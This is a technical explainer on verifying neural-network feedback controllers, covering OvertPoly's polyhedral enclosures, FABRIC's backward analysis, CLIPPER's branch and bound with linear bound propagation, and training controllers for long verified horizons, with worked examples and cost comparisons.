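When a bound is too loose to settle a question, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each one separately, and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose. MILP solvers apply it to ReLU switches, setting a switch to 0 in one case and to 1 in the other. Verifiers for single neural networks combine it with linear bound propagation, which gives a looser bound on each case but lets a graphics processor bound thousands at once. CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses this combination on a closed loop unrolled over all its steps. It takes its description of the plant from OvertPoly, an earlier MILP method from the same group.

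### Bounding a function of several variables on a grid

OVERT breaks a plant's update into functions of one variable, and the MILP solver has to recombine them. OvertPoly combines them beforehand and gives the solver one bound for each complete update function. It lays a grid over the possible states and stores a lower and an upper value at every grid point. It then cuts each grid cell into simplices, which are triangles for two variables and tetrahedra for three, and interpolates linearly between their corners. Akinwande and colleagues call the result a polyhedral enclosure, in which the function lies between a lower and an upper surface made of flat pieces. A square cell can be cut along either diagonal, and the bounds have to hold for both cuts.

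For a function of one variable, OvertPoly takes the values at the grid points from OVERT's secants and tangents. To add two functions, it puts both on the same grid, interpolates wherever one of them lacks a value, and adds their lower values and their upper values separately at each point. The product of two piecewise-linear functions is not piecewise linear, so for each cell OvertPoly finds the range of each factor and multiplies the two ranges as intervals. Each grid point then takes the weakest bounds among the cells that meet there.

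This rule can be very loose. Take the product xy for x and y between 0 and 1, with grid lines at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the cell nearest the origin the product lies in [0, 0.25], and in the opposite cell it lies in [0.25, 1]. The centre of the square belongs to both, so its bounds are 0 and 1, although the product there is 0.25. With grid lines every 0.1, the bounds at the centre are 0.16 and 0.36.

OvertPoly can bound a product of two variables with four linear inequalities known as the McCormick envelope. On the unit square they are xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ x + y − 1, xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y. At the centre, they bound xy between 0 and 0.5 without any grid lines inside the square. Akinwande and colleagues tested the envelope on five steps of the car problem, which the benchmark calls Unicycle. It made the final box 56% smaller by volume and raised the time from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds.

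### Turning the enclosure into a program

Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of its corners. OvertPoly's MILP therefore has one weight for each grid point and one binary variable for each triangle. The binary variables select a triangle, and only its corners may have weights above zero. The weighted average of the grid points equals the state, and the same weights applied to the stored values give the lower and upper bounds on the function. The grid in the last example has nine points and eight triangles, so it needs nine weights and eight binary variables.

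The number of simplices grows quickly with the number of variables. A more compact version numbers the simplices in binary, so eight triangles need only three binary variables, though more weights. This version cut the solving time from 520 to 354 seconds on TORA and from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds on the car. These gains are modest, and Akinwande and colleagues conclude that the number of binary variables does not dominate the solving time. Using CROWN to find the ranges of the controller's neurons cut the number of unstable neurons on TORA from 126 to 53, but reduced the time by only 13%.

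A query for one state variable rarely needs every part of the program. In the car problem, the commands change only the speed and heading. The first position coordinate after one step therefore does not depend on the controller, so its query needs only the enclosure of speed times the cosine of the heading. OvertPoly records such dependencies in a graph whose nodes are the enclosures and the controller, and leaves out the nodes a query does not need. This reduced the time from 186 to 12 seconds on cruise control and from 2.6 to 1.1 seconds on the pendulum.

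In an unrolled query, the graph has a copy of every node for each step, and a smaller share of the nodes is irrelevant. After two steps, the car's first coordinate depends on the first command. After three, it also depends on the first sine enclosure, because the second command depends on the other coordinate. A ten-step query has 30 nodes (ten cosine enclosures, ten sine enclosures and ten controllers) and can drop only the last controller and the last two sine enclosures. OvertPoly solved cruise control and the pendulum with one-step queries, so the large speed-ups above do not show how much the graph helps an unrolled query.

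### Two steps in one program, forwards and backwards

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write out OvertPoly's program for two steps. Let x be the current state, x' the state after one step and x'' the state after two. To bound one variable of x'' from below, the solver has to

minimize that variable of x'' subject to

- x lies in the current box
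- x' = x + (y + u + ε) δ, where u is the controller's command at x and y lies in the plant's enclosure at x
- x'' = x' + (y' + u' + ε') δ, where u' is the command at x' and y' lies in the enclosure at x'
- the disturbances ε and ε' lie in their fixed set

The second step has its own weights, binary variables and ReLU switches. The two copies share only x', which is the output of one and the input of the other. Longer queries add further copies in the same way. (Both papers print the equation for x' without the factor δ. This must be a slip, because FABRIC's backward program includes it.)

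FABRIC's own contribution is to use the same constraints backwards. It requires x'' to lie in the unsafe set, then minimizes and maximizes each variable of x, which gives a box around all states that could become unsafe two steps later. Building the enclosures requires a range for x, and at first the only one available is the whole region in which the system operates, which for the car spans 24 units in each position coordinate. FABRIC therefore solves the program, shrinks the region to the resulting box, builds new enclosures over it and solves again, for up to ten rounds. For five backward steps, these rounds reduced the volume of the sets by a factor of about 3.5 for the car and about 200 for the aircraft attitude problem.

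A safety proof can then combine forward and backward analysis. If the forward sets avoid the unsafe set up to step 47 of 50, and the forward set at step 47 does not intersect any of the sets from which the car could become unsafe within three more steps, then no trajectory can reach the unsafe set within the 50 steps. For the car with the smallest controller, the combined proof took 292 seconds, compared with 1,303 seconds for forward analysis alone. It used four forward queries of ten steps, one of seven steps and three backward steps.

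Forward analysis alone appears to have used five queries of ten steps, since its time almost matches the time reported in the OvertPoly paper. If the first four took equally long in both runs, the last one took at least 1,000 seconds. Much of the saving would then come from stopping the last query at seven steps instead of ten.

The comparison favours FABRIC somewhat, because a single forward run can also prove that the car reaches its goal. To prove this, FABRIC needs a second backward analysis, which finds states that are certain to reach the goal, and it took 281 seconds in total. Both proofs together still took less than half as long as the forward run. On TORA, where forward analysis took 2 to 3 seconds, the combination was slower. On the attitude problem, it sped up the safety proof by a factor of about 1.7 but slowed down the goal proof.

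### One plane below and one above

CLIPPER keeps OvertPoly's enclosures but not the MILP. Linear bound propagation needs a single linear lower bound and a single linear upper bound for every nonlinear node, whereas an enclosure has many flat pieces. CLIPPER therefore places one plane under the floor and one above the ceiling. Let L(p) and U(p) be the stored values at grid point p. For any list of slopes a, the lower plane is

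a·x + b, where b is the smallest value of L(p) − a·p over all grid points

The upper plane has its own slopes, and its intercept is the largest value of U(p) − a·p. The choice of b keeps the lower plane at or below L at every grid point. The lower plane and the floor are both linear on each simplex, so the plane also stays at or below the floor between grid points. The bound is therefore sound for any slopes.

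The v² term of the object slowed by drag shows why the slopes matter. On a grid with points at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, OVERT's tangents give the lower values 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for v², and its secants give the upper values 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 and 1. Slope 1 gives the lines v − 1/4 and v, the relational bounds that gave the exact range for the next speed, while slope 0 gives 0 and 1, which is only the range of v².

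CLIPPER searches for good slopes with gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. Akinwande and colleagues call the planes BART and their use as nodes in a bound-propagation graph RAIL. Existing tools have linear bounds for basic operations such as sines and products, but a RAIL node can bound a whole coupled term, such as speed times the cosine of heading.

The graph for T steps has the initial state and the T disturbances as inputs. Each step has a copy of the controller, the plant's RAIL nodes and a linear layer that computes the next state. Akinwande and colleagues prove that bound propagation through this graph gives a set that contains every reachable state at each step. This holds because each pair of planes or lines is valid as long as its node's inputs stay within the range for which CLIPPER constructed it, and substituting valid bounds into one another gives valid bounds. Linear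 layers add no error.

The ranges for the plant's planes come from preliminary one-step boxes, as in OVERT. The ranges for the controller's neurons come from plain interval arithmetic.

### Splitting a state or a neuron

CLIPPER keeps a list of subproblems. Each consists of a box of initial states and disturbances, possibly with limits on later state variables and on the inputs of certain neurons. The list starts with one subproblem that covers all trajectories. CLIPPER takes a subproblem from the list and bounds the property over it. If the bound proves the property, the subproblem is finished. If CLIPPER finds a counterexample, the search ends. Otherwise CLIPPER splits the subproblem in two and puts both halves back on the list. Every trajectory of a subproblem belongs to at least one of its halves, so once the list is empty, the property holds for all trajectories.

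One kind of split divides the range of a state variable at any step, such as the car's heading at step 20. One branch contains the trajectories whose heading at that step is at most some value, and the other contains the rest. In each branch, every enclosure that uses this heading covers a smaller range. The controller's input range also shrinks, which can make neurons stable.

For v² on [0, 1], the two lines with slope 1 are 1/4 apart. After a cut at 0.5, the two lines have slope 1/2 on the left and 3/2 on the right, and are 1/8 apart on each side. Cuts at 0.25 and 0.75 then make the lines coincide with OVERT's bounds. Splitting this enclosure further doesn't tighten the bounds, because only a new enclosure over a smaller range can come closer to the curve.

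Cuts work best on grid lines. If CLIPPER cuts the speed range at 0.4 and the nearest grid lines are at 0.25 and 0.5, the lower part has to use the enclosure up to 0.5 and the upper part has to use it from 0.25. The bounds remain sound, but the solver covers the speeds between 0.25 and 0.5 twice.

The other kind of split fixes the branch of a ReLU, as a MILP solver does. In linear bound propagation, this split alone may not tighten the bound. For example, the position of the object on the line at step 3 is p3 = p0 − 2·a0 − a1, where a0 and a1 are ReLU outputs. If both lower lines have slope 0, the upper bound is p0, which is at most 1. Splitting the first ReLU gives a case with p0 ≥ 0, where a0 = p0 and p3 is therefore at most −p0. But bound propagation still maximizes over the whole initial box, so it gets 1 again, at p0 = −1, which this case excludes.

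The β-CROWN technique adds the missing condition to the bound. Since p0 ≥ 0 in this case, −p0 + β·p0 is also an upper bound for any β ≥ 0, and β = 1 makes it 0. In the other case, p0 ≤ 0, so a0 is 0 and p3 is at most p0. Then p0 − β·p0 is also an upper bound, and β = 1 again makes it 0. So p3 never exceeds 0 in either case, and this bound is exact. Cutting the initial state at p0 = 0 gives the same result without β, because it shrinks the box itself.

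### Choosing the next split

A loop with 50 steps and four state variables has 200 places for a state split, not counting its neurons. General-purpose verifiers use simple rules to choose among splits. In their tutorial on α-β-CROWN, Li and colleagues describe one such rule for splitting the input box. Bound propagation gives a lower bound that is a linear function of the inputs. The rule multiplies the absolute value of each input's coefficient by the width of its range and splits the input with the largest product. If the bound is 3·x1 + 0.5·x2 and the ranges have widths 0.1 and 2, the products are 0.3 and 1, so the verifier splits x2 even though the bound is steeper in x1.

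CLIPPER's rule for choosing what to split, MUNI, has to compare states at different steps with neurons. It backpropagates through the graph to find the gradient of the bound with respect to each node, and uses the gradient's size to estimate how much a split there would help. CLIPPER then cuts the node's range at the midpoint, or at the grid line nearest the midpoint for a plant enclosure. Akinwande and colleagues do not mention a factor for the width of the range, and they leave better rules to future work.

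In their experiments on twelve benchmark problems, MUNI never chose a neuron to split. They explain that the controllers were small and that the plant caused most of the relaxation error that affected the bounds. In the car problem, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the initial one-step pass. Mixing state and neuron splits is central to the algorithm's design, but the benchmarks tested only state splits. A loop with a large network and a simple plant would be a better test. The image-based braking system comes close to this, but MUNI chose no neuron there either.

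### New preliminary sets for every cell

A cut at step t divides the box of possible states at that step into cells. The planes that CLIPPER draws over a cell, and all bounds on later states that depend on those planes, are valid only for trajectories that pass through that cell. Each cell therefore needs its own preliminary sets for the steps after t, which CLIPPER computes by restarting its one-step pass from the cell.

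The object with drag shows what would go wrong otherwise. Starting from speeds in [0, 1], its speed after one step is in [0, 0.25]. Cutting this range at 0.125 gives two cells. The speed after the second step is at most 0.109 from the lower cell and between 0.109 and 0.1875 from the upper cell. An object that starts at 0.5 has speeds of 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.152 after the first three steps. If CLIPPER used the secant for v² over [0, 0.109] for both cells, the secant would be too low at 0.1875, and the resulting bound would put this object's speed after the third step at 0.167 or more, which is false.

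Keeping the sets from before the cut would be sound but lose most of the gain. A secant can exceed v² by up to 0.0088 over the old range for the second step, [0, 0.1875], but by at most 0.0015 over the upper cell's range.

After restarting the one-step pass, CLIPPER propagates bounds backwards over the remaining steps. A cell passes if its bounds satisfy the property, and the check succeeds only if every cell passes. Cutting the box at step t into cells reduces relaxation error in later steps, but it cannot remove unreachable states from the box. For the object on the line, the box at step 2 contains the unreachable state p2 = −1, v2 = −2. Some cell contains this state no matter how finely one cuts the box, so the lower bound on p3 stays at −3.

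### Two ablations

Akinwande and colleagues measured the effects of two of CLIPPER's design choices separately. The first is to bound each product of speed and cosine or sine with a single pair of planes. They compared this with two versions that relax the cosine or sine and the product separately and let bound propagation combine them. One uses OVERT's bounds for each piece, and the other uses CROWN's built-in lines. All three versions used 50 gradient steps and no splits.

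The second comparison is between a version that could split states at any step and one that could split only the initial set. Both stopped at 96 cells.

| Problem | Version | Volume of the set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, step 15 | One pair of planes per product | 4.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.4 s |
| Car, step 15 | Separate pieces, OVERT's bounds | 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ | 88.3 s |
| Car, step 15 | Separate pieces, CROWN's lines | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 88.0 s |
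| Car, last step | Splits of the initial set only | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 86.1 s |
| Car, last step | Splits at any step | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 107.9 s |
| Attitude, last step | Splits of the initial set only | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,272 s |
| Attitude, last step | Splits at any step | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 s |

Relaxing the pieces separately made the set 3.3 times smaller but took seven times as long. Because the car has four state variables, this difference corresponds to CLIPPER's boxes being about 35% wider in each direction. CLIPPER's single planes probably lose precision in OvertPoly's rule for products, which is already loose before CLIPPER fits a plane to it. Both versions ran for the same number of gradient steps, not the same time. CLIPPER could have used the 76 seconds it saved to do splits, and the paper does not report which version would then be tighter.

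Splitting at any step made the final sets 1.4 times smaller for the car and 1.7 times smaller for the attitude problem, and took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. Per state variable, the boxes were only about 8% narrower. This is a small gain for a feature that single-network verifiers lack, and it was measured on only two plants. The tighter sets may also be unnecessary for a proof. On the attitude problem, reaching 96 cells took more than half an hour, while CLIPPER proved the property in 3.5 seconds.

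### Unrolling only where a check fails

Like CARV, CLIPPER computes one-step boxes by default and poses unrolled queries only for steps where a check fails. It can use branch and bound for both. For the one-step boxes, CLIPPER runs branch and bound twice per state variable, once for each end of the interval, so the car needs eight runs per step.

CLIPPER solved ten of the twelve benchmark problems, more than any other tool in the comparison. Akinwande and colleagues do not report which problems needed unrolled queries, so the results do not show how much of this success is due to unrolling. One-step boxes with splitting may have been enough for many of the problems.

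Their appendix describes the unrolled queries for the image-based braking system. CLIPPER worked on the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. It first checked whether the car would stop in time even without braking, which requires no analysis of the network. If that failed, it computed one-step boxes. If one of those boxes failed the check, it bounded the loop from the failing step back to the starting cell in a single backward pass, with separate latent variables for the image at each step.

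For every neuron in these queries, CLIPPER used the narrower of the ranges from the unrolled graph and the one-step pass. Narrower ranges do not always give tighter bounds, because the slope of a ReLU's lower line can change with the range. CLIPPER therefore keeps the better of the one-step and unrolled bounds at every step, so the unrolled query cannot make the result worse.

Together, the three checks settled 1,116 of the cells in 120 GPU-hours. Akinwande and colleagues expected the other 2,752 to need neuron splits. Their later analysis of the same system settled those cells.

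### How general-purpose verifiers treat closed loops

α-β-CROWN accepts any graph made of operations it supports, so one can chain several steps of a loop and submit them as a single network, as Cai and colleagues did. It can also split neurons and the ranges of other nonlinear operations inside the graph. But the examples in the tutorial by Li and colleagues mostly contain only one step. To compute reachable sets, they bound the next state over a box and repeat the calculation from the resulting box. This is the one-step method, with the concretization error that comes with it.

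For most other control problems, the tutorial avoids reachable sets and checks a condition on a single step that implies a result for all time. The best-known example uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the state where the system should settle and positive everywhere else. Let g(x) be the next state of the loop, B a box around the target state, and ρ and κ positive constants. The verifier has to prove for every x in B that

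either V(x) ≥ ρ, or g(x) lies in B and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

A state in B with V(x) below ρ therefore has a successor in B with a smaller value of V, so the condition applies again at every later step. V shrinks towards zero, and the system converges to the target. For the loop x' = x/2 with V(x) = x², V falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so the condition holds with κ = 3/4.

The condition needs the "either … or" form because α-β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, but the set of states with V(x) below ρ usually has a curved boundary. The verifier splits the box into cells and discards a cell as soon as one of the alternatives holds throughout it. Li and colleagues recast two other conditions in the same way. One uses a barrier function to show that the system never leaves a safe set, and the other shows that neighbouring trajectories move closer together.

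These proofs need only one copy of the loop, however long the system runs. But someone must first find a suitable function V, and the proof covers only the states inside B with V(x) below ρ. This set may be much smaller than the set of states from which the system is safe. Unrolled queries need no such function, but they cover only a fixed number of steps.

The tutorial does use a graph over a whole horizon for planning. In model predictive control, a computer repeatedly chooses the next H commands to minimize their total cost. Here the graph contains H copies of the plant but no controller, and its inputs are the commands. Branch and bound splits the command ranges into cells and computes a lower bound on the cost in each, while a gradient search looks for low-cost command sequences. Branch and bound can discard any cell whose lower bound exceeds the best cost found so far. When the lowest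 remaining bound comes close to that cost, this proves that no other sequence within the allowed ranges can have a much lower cost.

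## Training controllers for long verified horizons

When the bounds on a closed loop are too loose to prove anything, the remedy can be a tighter method, more computing time, or a different controller. Li and colleagues point out that linear bound propagation is differentiable, so a training algorithm can calculate how each controller weight affects the bound on a later state. The algorithm can then adjust the weights to tighten that bound while still training for reward. The resulting controller may allow a proof over many more steps than one trained for reward alone.

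### Same commands, different bounds

Suppose an object's position x lies between −1 and 1, and each step changes it to x + u. The controller's command is u = −x/2, which halves the distance to zero at every step. A ReLU network can compute this command in more than one way:

network A: u = −½·max(x, 0) + ½·max(−x, 0)

network B: u = ½ − ½·max(x + 1, 0)

Both networks give the same command for every x between −1 and 1, so they earn the same reward. But both neurons in network A are unstable, and with the slopes from CROWN's rule, the bound on the next position is [−1, 1]. A one-step method that restarts from this box gets the same box at every later step. The neuron in network B is stable because x + 1 is never negative, so the bounds are exact and shrink to [−1/2, 1/2], [−1/4, 1/4] and so on. Better slopes would make the bound for network A exact too, but they are harder to find in an unrolled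 graph with many unstable neurons. Training with a penalty on loose bounds favours networks like B.

Training can also reduce the slope s of the closed loop, which is the factor by which one step multiplies a small difference between two states. If each step multiplies the existing error in the bounds by s and adds a new error e, the total error after 50 steps is about 45,000e when s is 1.2, but less than 10e when s is 0.9. Making the controller gentler can raise s. With the command u = −wx, for example, s is |1 − w|, which is smallest at w = 1 and grows as w moves away from 1 in either direction.

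Sidrane and colleagues saw an early sign that training affects verification when L1 regularization, a penalty on large weights, sped up OVERT's set computation. That penalty does not depend on any bounds, whereas *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains the critic, a network that estimates future reward, on whole sets of states and actions. The training pulls every point of the critic's output set towards the target value.

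### A penalty on overlap with the unsafe region

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) used bounds over many steps to train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error towards a higher reward. They wanted controllers that earn a high reward, stay safe in simulation, and are proven safe for the first K steps. They modelled the plant with a small ReLU network, so α-β-CROWN can bound k steps as a chain of k copies of the plant model and controller.

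The training loss is the usual loss for safe reinforcement learning plus λ times a penalty on the bounds. If a state variable has to avoid the interval [a, b] and its computed bounds are [l, u], the penalty is

max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

This penalty is zero when the bounds lie entirely on one side of the interval and positive when they overlap it. Suppose a drone has to avoid positions between 0.6 and 0.7, and the bounds on its position are [0.4, 0.65]. The penalty is 0.05 · 0.3 = 0.015. Its derivative is 0.3 with respect to the upper bound and −0.05 with respect to the lower bound, so training pushes the upper bound down and, more weakly, the lower bound up. This moves the drone's positions away from the obstacle in the shorter direction and also narrows the bounds.

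The weight λ rises as the penalty shrinks, so the weighted penalty keeps a fixed share of the total loss. Once the penalty is very small, λ reaches a cap and the share falls.

### Adding one step at a time

Wu and colleagues start with a controller trained by an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm. They divide the initial set into a grid of cells and train in K phases. In phase k, α-β-CROWN bounds the state after k steps from each cell. Cells whose bounds overlap the unsafe region are included in the penalty, and the phase ends when no such cells remain or after a maximum number of rounds.

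Training for step 20 could undo the safety of step 12. So at the end of each phase, the algorithm stores the cells whose bounds came close to the unsafe region and keeps them in the penalty for the rest of training. It merges stored cells from neighbouring steps into groups to avoid building a separate graph for every earlier step.

Even so, computing the gradient of a 50-step bound requires a graph with 50 copies of the loop in GPU memory. Wu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the horizon into queries of several steps and restarting between them, which they call incremental verification. The gradient passes only through the last query, so its memory use does not grow with the horizon. The table gives the time for 20 training epochs on a single cell.

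| Task | Steps | With restarts | Without restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 5 | 9.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Lane following | 20 | 24.8 s | 185.5 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 5 | 31.0 s | 30.9 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 8 | 49.9 s | 403.6 s |

Restarts normally loosen the bounds. Wu and colleagues expect little loosening here, because the same controller acts at every step and training has already tightened the box at the restart. They measured the time saved but did not compare the bounds with and without restarts.

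The queries have to cover several steps because of inertia. Suppose positions below −1.5 are unsafe for the object on the line. An unrolled query bounds its position at step 2 by [−1, 0], so a two-step penalty is zero. But an object that starts at 0.8 is at 0 after two steps with a velocity of −1.6, so it will be at −1.6 after the third step whatever the controller does at step 2. Only earlier commands could have prevented this, and a query has to start before step 2 to include them.

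### Several controllers for one initial set

After the last phase, some cells may still lack a proof. Wu and colleagues keep the controller for the cells that have a proof and group the others by type of violation, such as a possible collision with a particular obstacle. For each group, they train a copy of the controller further and verify it again, and they repeat this until every cell has a controller with a proof for all K steps. In operation, the initial state determines which controller runs.

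The gain from using several controllers was largest for the 3D quadrotor, a drone with four rotors and 12 state variables. One controller had a proof for 74.7% of the initial set, and several together covered all of it. In three simpler tasks, a single controller covered 96.9% to 99.0% of the initial set.

Separate controllers may also help when trajectories pass an obstacle on different sides, which caused Reach-LP's forward sets to include the obstacle. Alternatively, further training can make all trajectories from a cell pass on the same side.

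### Verified steps and reward

Wu and colleagues compared their controllers with six methods for safe reinforcement learning, which penalize or restrict unsafe behaviour during training but do not use multi-step bounds. A method's verified horizon is the largest number of steps for which the proof covers the entire initial set. The reward is an average over ten full episodes.

| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Best baseline | Reward | Baselines' rewards |
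|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 326 to 383 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles by car | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 287 to 393 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 339 to 411 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 362 to 374 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 79 to 145 |

The baselines had short verified horizons for different reasons. In lane following, the best baseline was verified over all 80 steps for 99.8% of the initial set, but the remaining 0.2% reduced its verified horizon for the whole set to 7 steps. In the car task, the baselines violated a constraint within 50 steps on 6% to 12% of the sampled starts, so no verifier could have proved them safe.

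The quadrotor with moving obstacles gives the clearest evidence for training on bounds. Five of the six baselines were safe over 50 steps from more than 99% of the sampled starts, but α-β-CROWN's bounds were too loose to prove this for any part of the initial set. Wu and colleagues did not count unstable neurons or measure slopes, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

The plant networks are small, with two layers of 6 to 16 neurons, and the proofs hold for these networks without accounting for their error in modeling the plant. The quadrotors' time step is 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second of flight and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds.

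The longest horizon, in lane following, came with the largest loss of reward, with the controller earning 34% to 44% less than the baselines. The reward for each step is e^(−d), where d is the distance from the target state, in which the car drives along the centre of the lane at the target speed. Over 500 steps, a reward of 214 corresponds to a constant distance of about 0.85, and a reward of 383 to about 0.27. Driving well below the target speed would reduce the reward and would probably make the controller easier to verify, but Wu and colleagues do not report the car's speeds.

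In the car task, the new controllers earned the highest reward. In the three quadrotor tasks, they earned 2%, 3% and 16% less than the best baseline, and these differences are within or close to the spread between episodes. No experiment trained controllers for several horizons on the same task, so the results do not show how much the reward falls with each additional step.

### After the last verified step

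A proof for K steps does not cover step K + 1. Training against K-step bounds does not solve this problem, because the penalty is zero for a controller that avoids every obstacle through step K and hits one at step K + 1. The object on the line would do this with K = 2. Wu and colleagues describe this guarantee as a key limitation of their approach because it is weaker than a proof that a system never leaves a safe set.

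As evidence for the later steps, they simulated ten million sampled initial states in every task, and none led to a violation within 500 steps. If the samples were random, the share of unsafe starts is very probably below one in a million. This is strong evidence about typical starts, but it does not rule out the rare failures that verification is meant to exclude. Proofs without a time limit need a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, and Li and colleagues describe ways to train one together with the controller.

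### Gradients through Taylor models

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026), Shen and Chou train on certified sets without unrolling the graph. Their tool, DiffReach, represents the possible states with Taylor models and keeps the polynomials linear or nearly linear, so each state variable is roughly a linear function of the initial state plus an error interval.

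For the object on the line, the position after step 1 is p1 = p0. The velocity is −max(p0, 0), which lies between −p0/2 − 1/2 and −p0/2. The two lines have the same slope, so a Taylor model can represent them as

v1 = −p0/2 − 1/4 + r, with r between −1/4 and 1/4

Adding the position gives p2 = p0/2 − 1/4 + r, which lies in [−1, 1/2]. The true range is [−1, 0], and a box after step 1 would have given [−2, 1]. One more step gives [−2, 1/2] for p3, compared with [−4, 1] for the boxes. An unrolled query also gives [−2, 1/2] if its lower lines have slope 1/2.

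DiffReach obtains the parallel lines from CROWN by requiring CROWN's upper and lower bounds on a network to have the same slope. The linear part preserves the dependence on the initial state from step to step, and each CROWN computation covers only one network. However, errors in the interval part cannot cancel in later steps, whereas they could in a backward pass through the whole graph. In the comparison on random networks, joint CROWN bounds were slightly tighter, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster.

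The set computation must be fast because training repeats it at every update. Shen and Chou sum the widths of the computed sets over all state variables and steps, then add the logarithm of one plus this total to the ordinary training loss. Since every operation is differentiable, the gradient passes from the widths back through all steps to the network's weights. During training, the horizon grows from one step to its full length, while the initial box shrinks from a larger size to the intended one.

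This penalty does not involve an unsafe region, so one trained network can serve several safety properties. Training with it may also put effort into state variables that do not matter for safety, which the penalty of Wu and colleagues would leave out.

Shen and Chou tested the method on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, using 1,000 random initial sets. The resulting sets were substantially smaller than with ordinary training, but prediction or tracking was slightly worse. In further tests, a planner that used these models and penalized large or unsafe sets succeeded more often under strong disturbances than an ordinary planner with ordinary models. The paper reports set sizes and success rates but no verified horizons, so its results are not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

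The quadrotor experiments also measured how the sets grow beyond the training horizon. The table gives the median ratio of the computed volume to the volume covered by densely sampled trajectories.

| Horizon relative to the original test | Learned model, fixed commands | Neural controller | Neural controller, initial set split into 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 3× | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
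| 5× | 1.89 | 18.6 | 6.24 |

The learned model advances in discrete steps and follows commands fixed in advance, while the neural controller acts on a continuous-time plant and its bounds also cover the motion between commands. These ratios understate the growth for the controller because they exclude runs whose sets became infinitely large. This happened in 42% of the controller's runs without splitting, and splitting the initial set along the drone's three orientation angles reduced that to 24%.

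## What each further step costs and what else the time could buy

Training can make a controller easier to bound, but each further step of an unrolled query still adds another copy of the controller and the plant to the graph. That copy can multiply the computing time of a MILP solver, while the time for a linear bound propagation pass grows at most with the square of the number of steps. The same time could instead be used to split the initial set, or to compute sets that describe the states in more detail than boxes do.

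### Switch settings in a MILP

If a controller has m unstable neurons at every step, a MILP over T steps has mT switches for the controller, and in the worst case the solver has to examine all 2^(mT) settings of them. With m = 5 and T = 20, there are 2^100 settings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Restarting every five steps replaces this program with four programs of 25 switches each, with a total of 4 × 2^25 settings, or about 1.3 × 10⁸. Going one step at a time gives 20 × 2^5 = 640 settings.

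With a fixed restart interval, the worst-case computation grows in proportion to the horizon, so it doubles from 20 steps to 40. Lengthening the interval increases it much faster, because each added step multiplies the number of settings per query by 32.

Solvers rarely come close to these numbers. Each added step gave NSVerify's pendulum queries hundreds more binary variables but only roughly tripled their solving time. One reason is that the solver relaxes the switches it has not yet set. If it has fixed ten of 100 switches and the relaxation shows that no setting of the other 90 can beat the best solution so far, it can discard 2^90 settings at once.

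Many settings are also impossible. For example, the first two pushes on the object on the line have four on/off combinations, but both depend on the same position, so they are either both on or both off. (If the object starts at exactly zero, the setting makes no difference.) In a loop that settles towards a target, the set of states also shrinks, so fewer neurons remain unstable.

Geometry also limits the number of on/off settings, but not enough to give a useful guarantee. With a linear plant that has two state variables and a controller that has a single layer of five neurons, each neuron switches on along a line in the plane of states. Five lines cut a plane into at most 16 pieces, so at most 16 of the 32 on/off settings can occur in one step. The next step can cut each piece into up to 16 more, so 20 steps still allow about 1.2 × 10²⁴ pieces.

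The number of unstable neurons is a poor guide to solving time. In the car problem, Akinwande and colleagues counted seven unstable neurons, which allow only 128 on/off combinations, yet OvertPoly needed more than an hour. Its programs also contain binary variables for the plant.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, point out that general-purpose MILP solvers do not exploit the structure of these problems. Their method unrolls the loop, branches on the initial set instead of the neurons, and bounds each resulting cell with a fast propagation method. The number of possible splits then depends on the state variables and not on the number of ReLUs in the graph.

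The propagation method requires a plain chain of layers, but the plant adds the old state, which bypasses the controller, to the effect of the command. Entesari and Fazlyab remove the bypass by writing each state variable as x = max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) and passing both parts through the controller's layers. This is exact, but at each step it adds two unstable neurons for every state variable that can have either sign, and the propagation method has to relax those too.

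### Layer visits in backward propagation

Backward propagation needs a range for each neuron's input before it can choose the lines that bound the neuron's output. The tightest ranges usually come from a separate backward pass from each layer to the initial state. In a loop with L layers per step, the k-th layer from the start needs a pass over k layers, so T steps take 1 + 2 + … + TL layer visits, or about (TL)²/2. A one-step method stops each pass at the start of its own step and needs about TL²/2 visits, a factor of T fewer.

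| 20 steps | Switch settings with 5 unstable neurons per step | Layer visits with 4 layers per step |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 640 | 200 |
| Restart every 5 steps | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 840 |
| Fully unrolled | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3,240 |

The table gives exact visit totals. The ratio between the last and first rows is 16 here and approaches 20 as the number of layers per step grows.

Preliminary sets avoid most of the extra visits. The one-step passes supply all the ranges in 200 visits, and one further pass over 80 layers bounds the final state. Bounding the state after every step takes 840 further visits, or 1,040 in total. These further visits also take less computation, because a pass that bounds a car's four state variables carries four rows of coefficients, compared with 100 for a pass that bounds a layer of 100 neurons.

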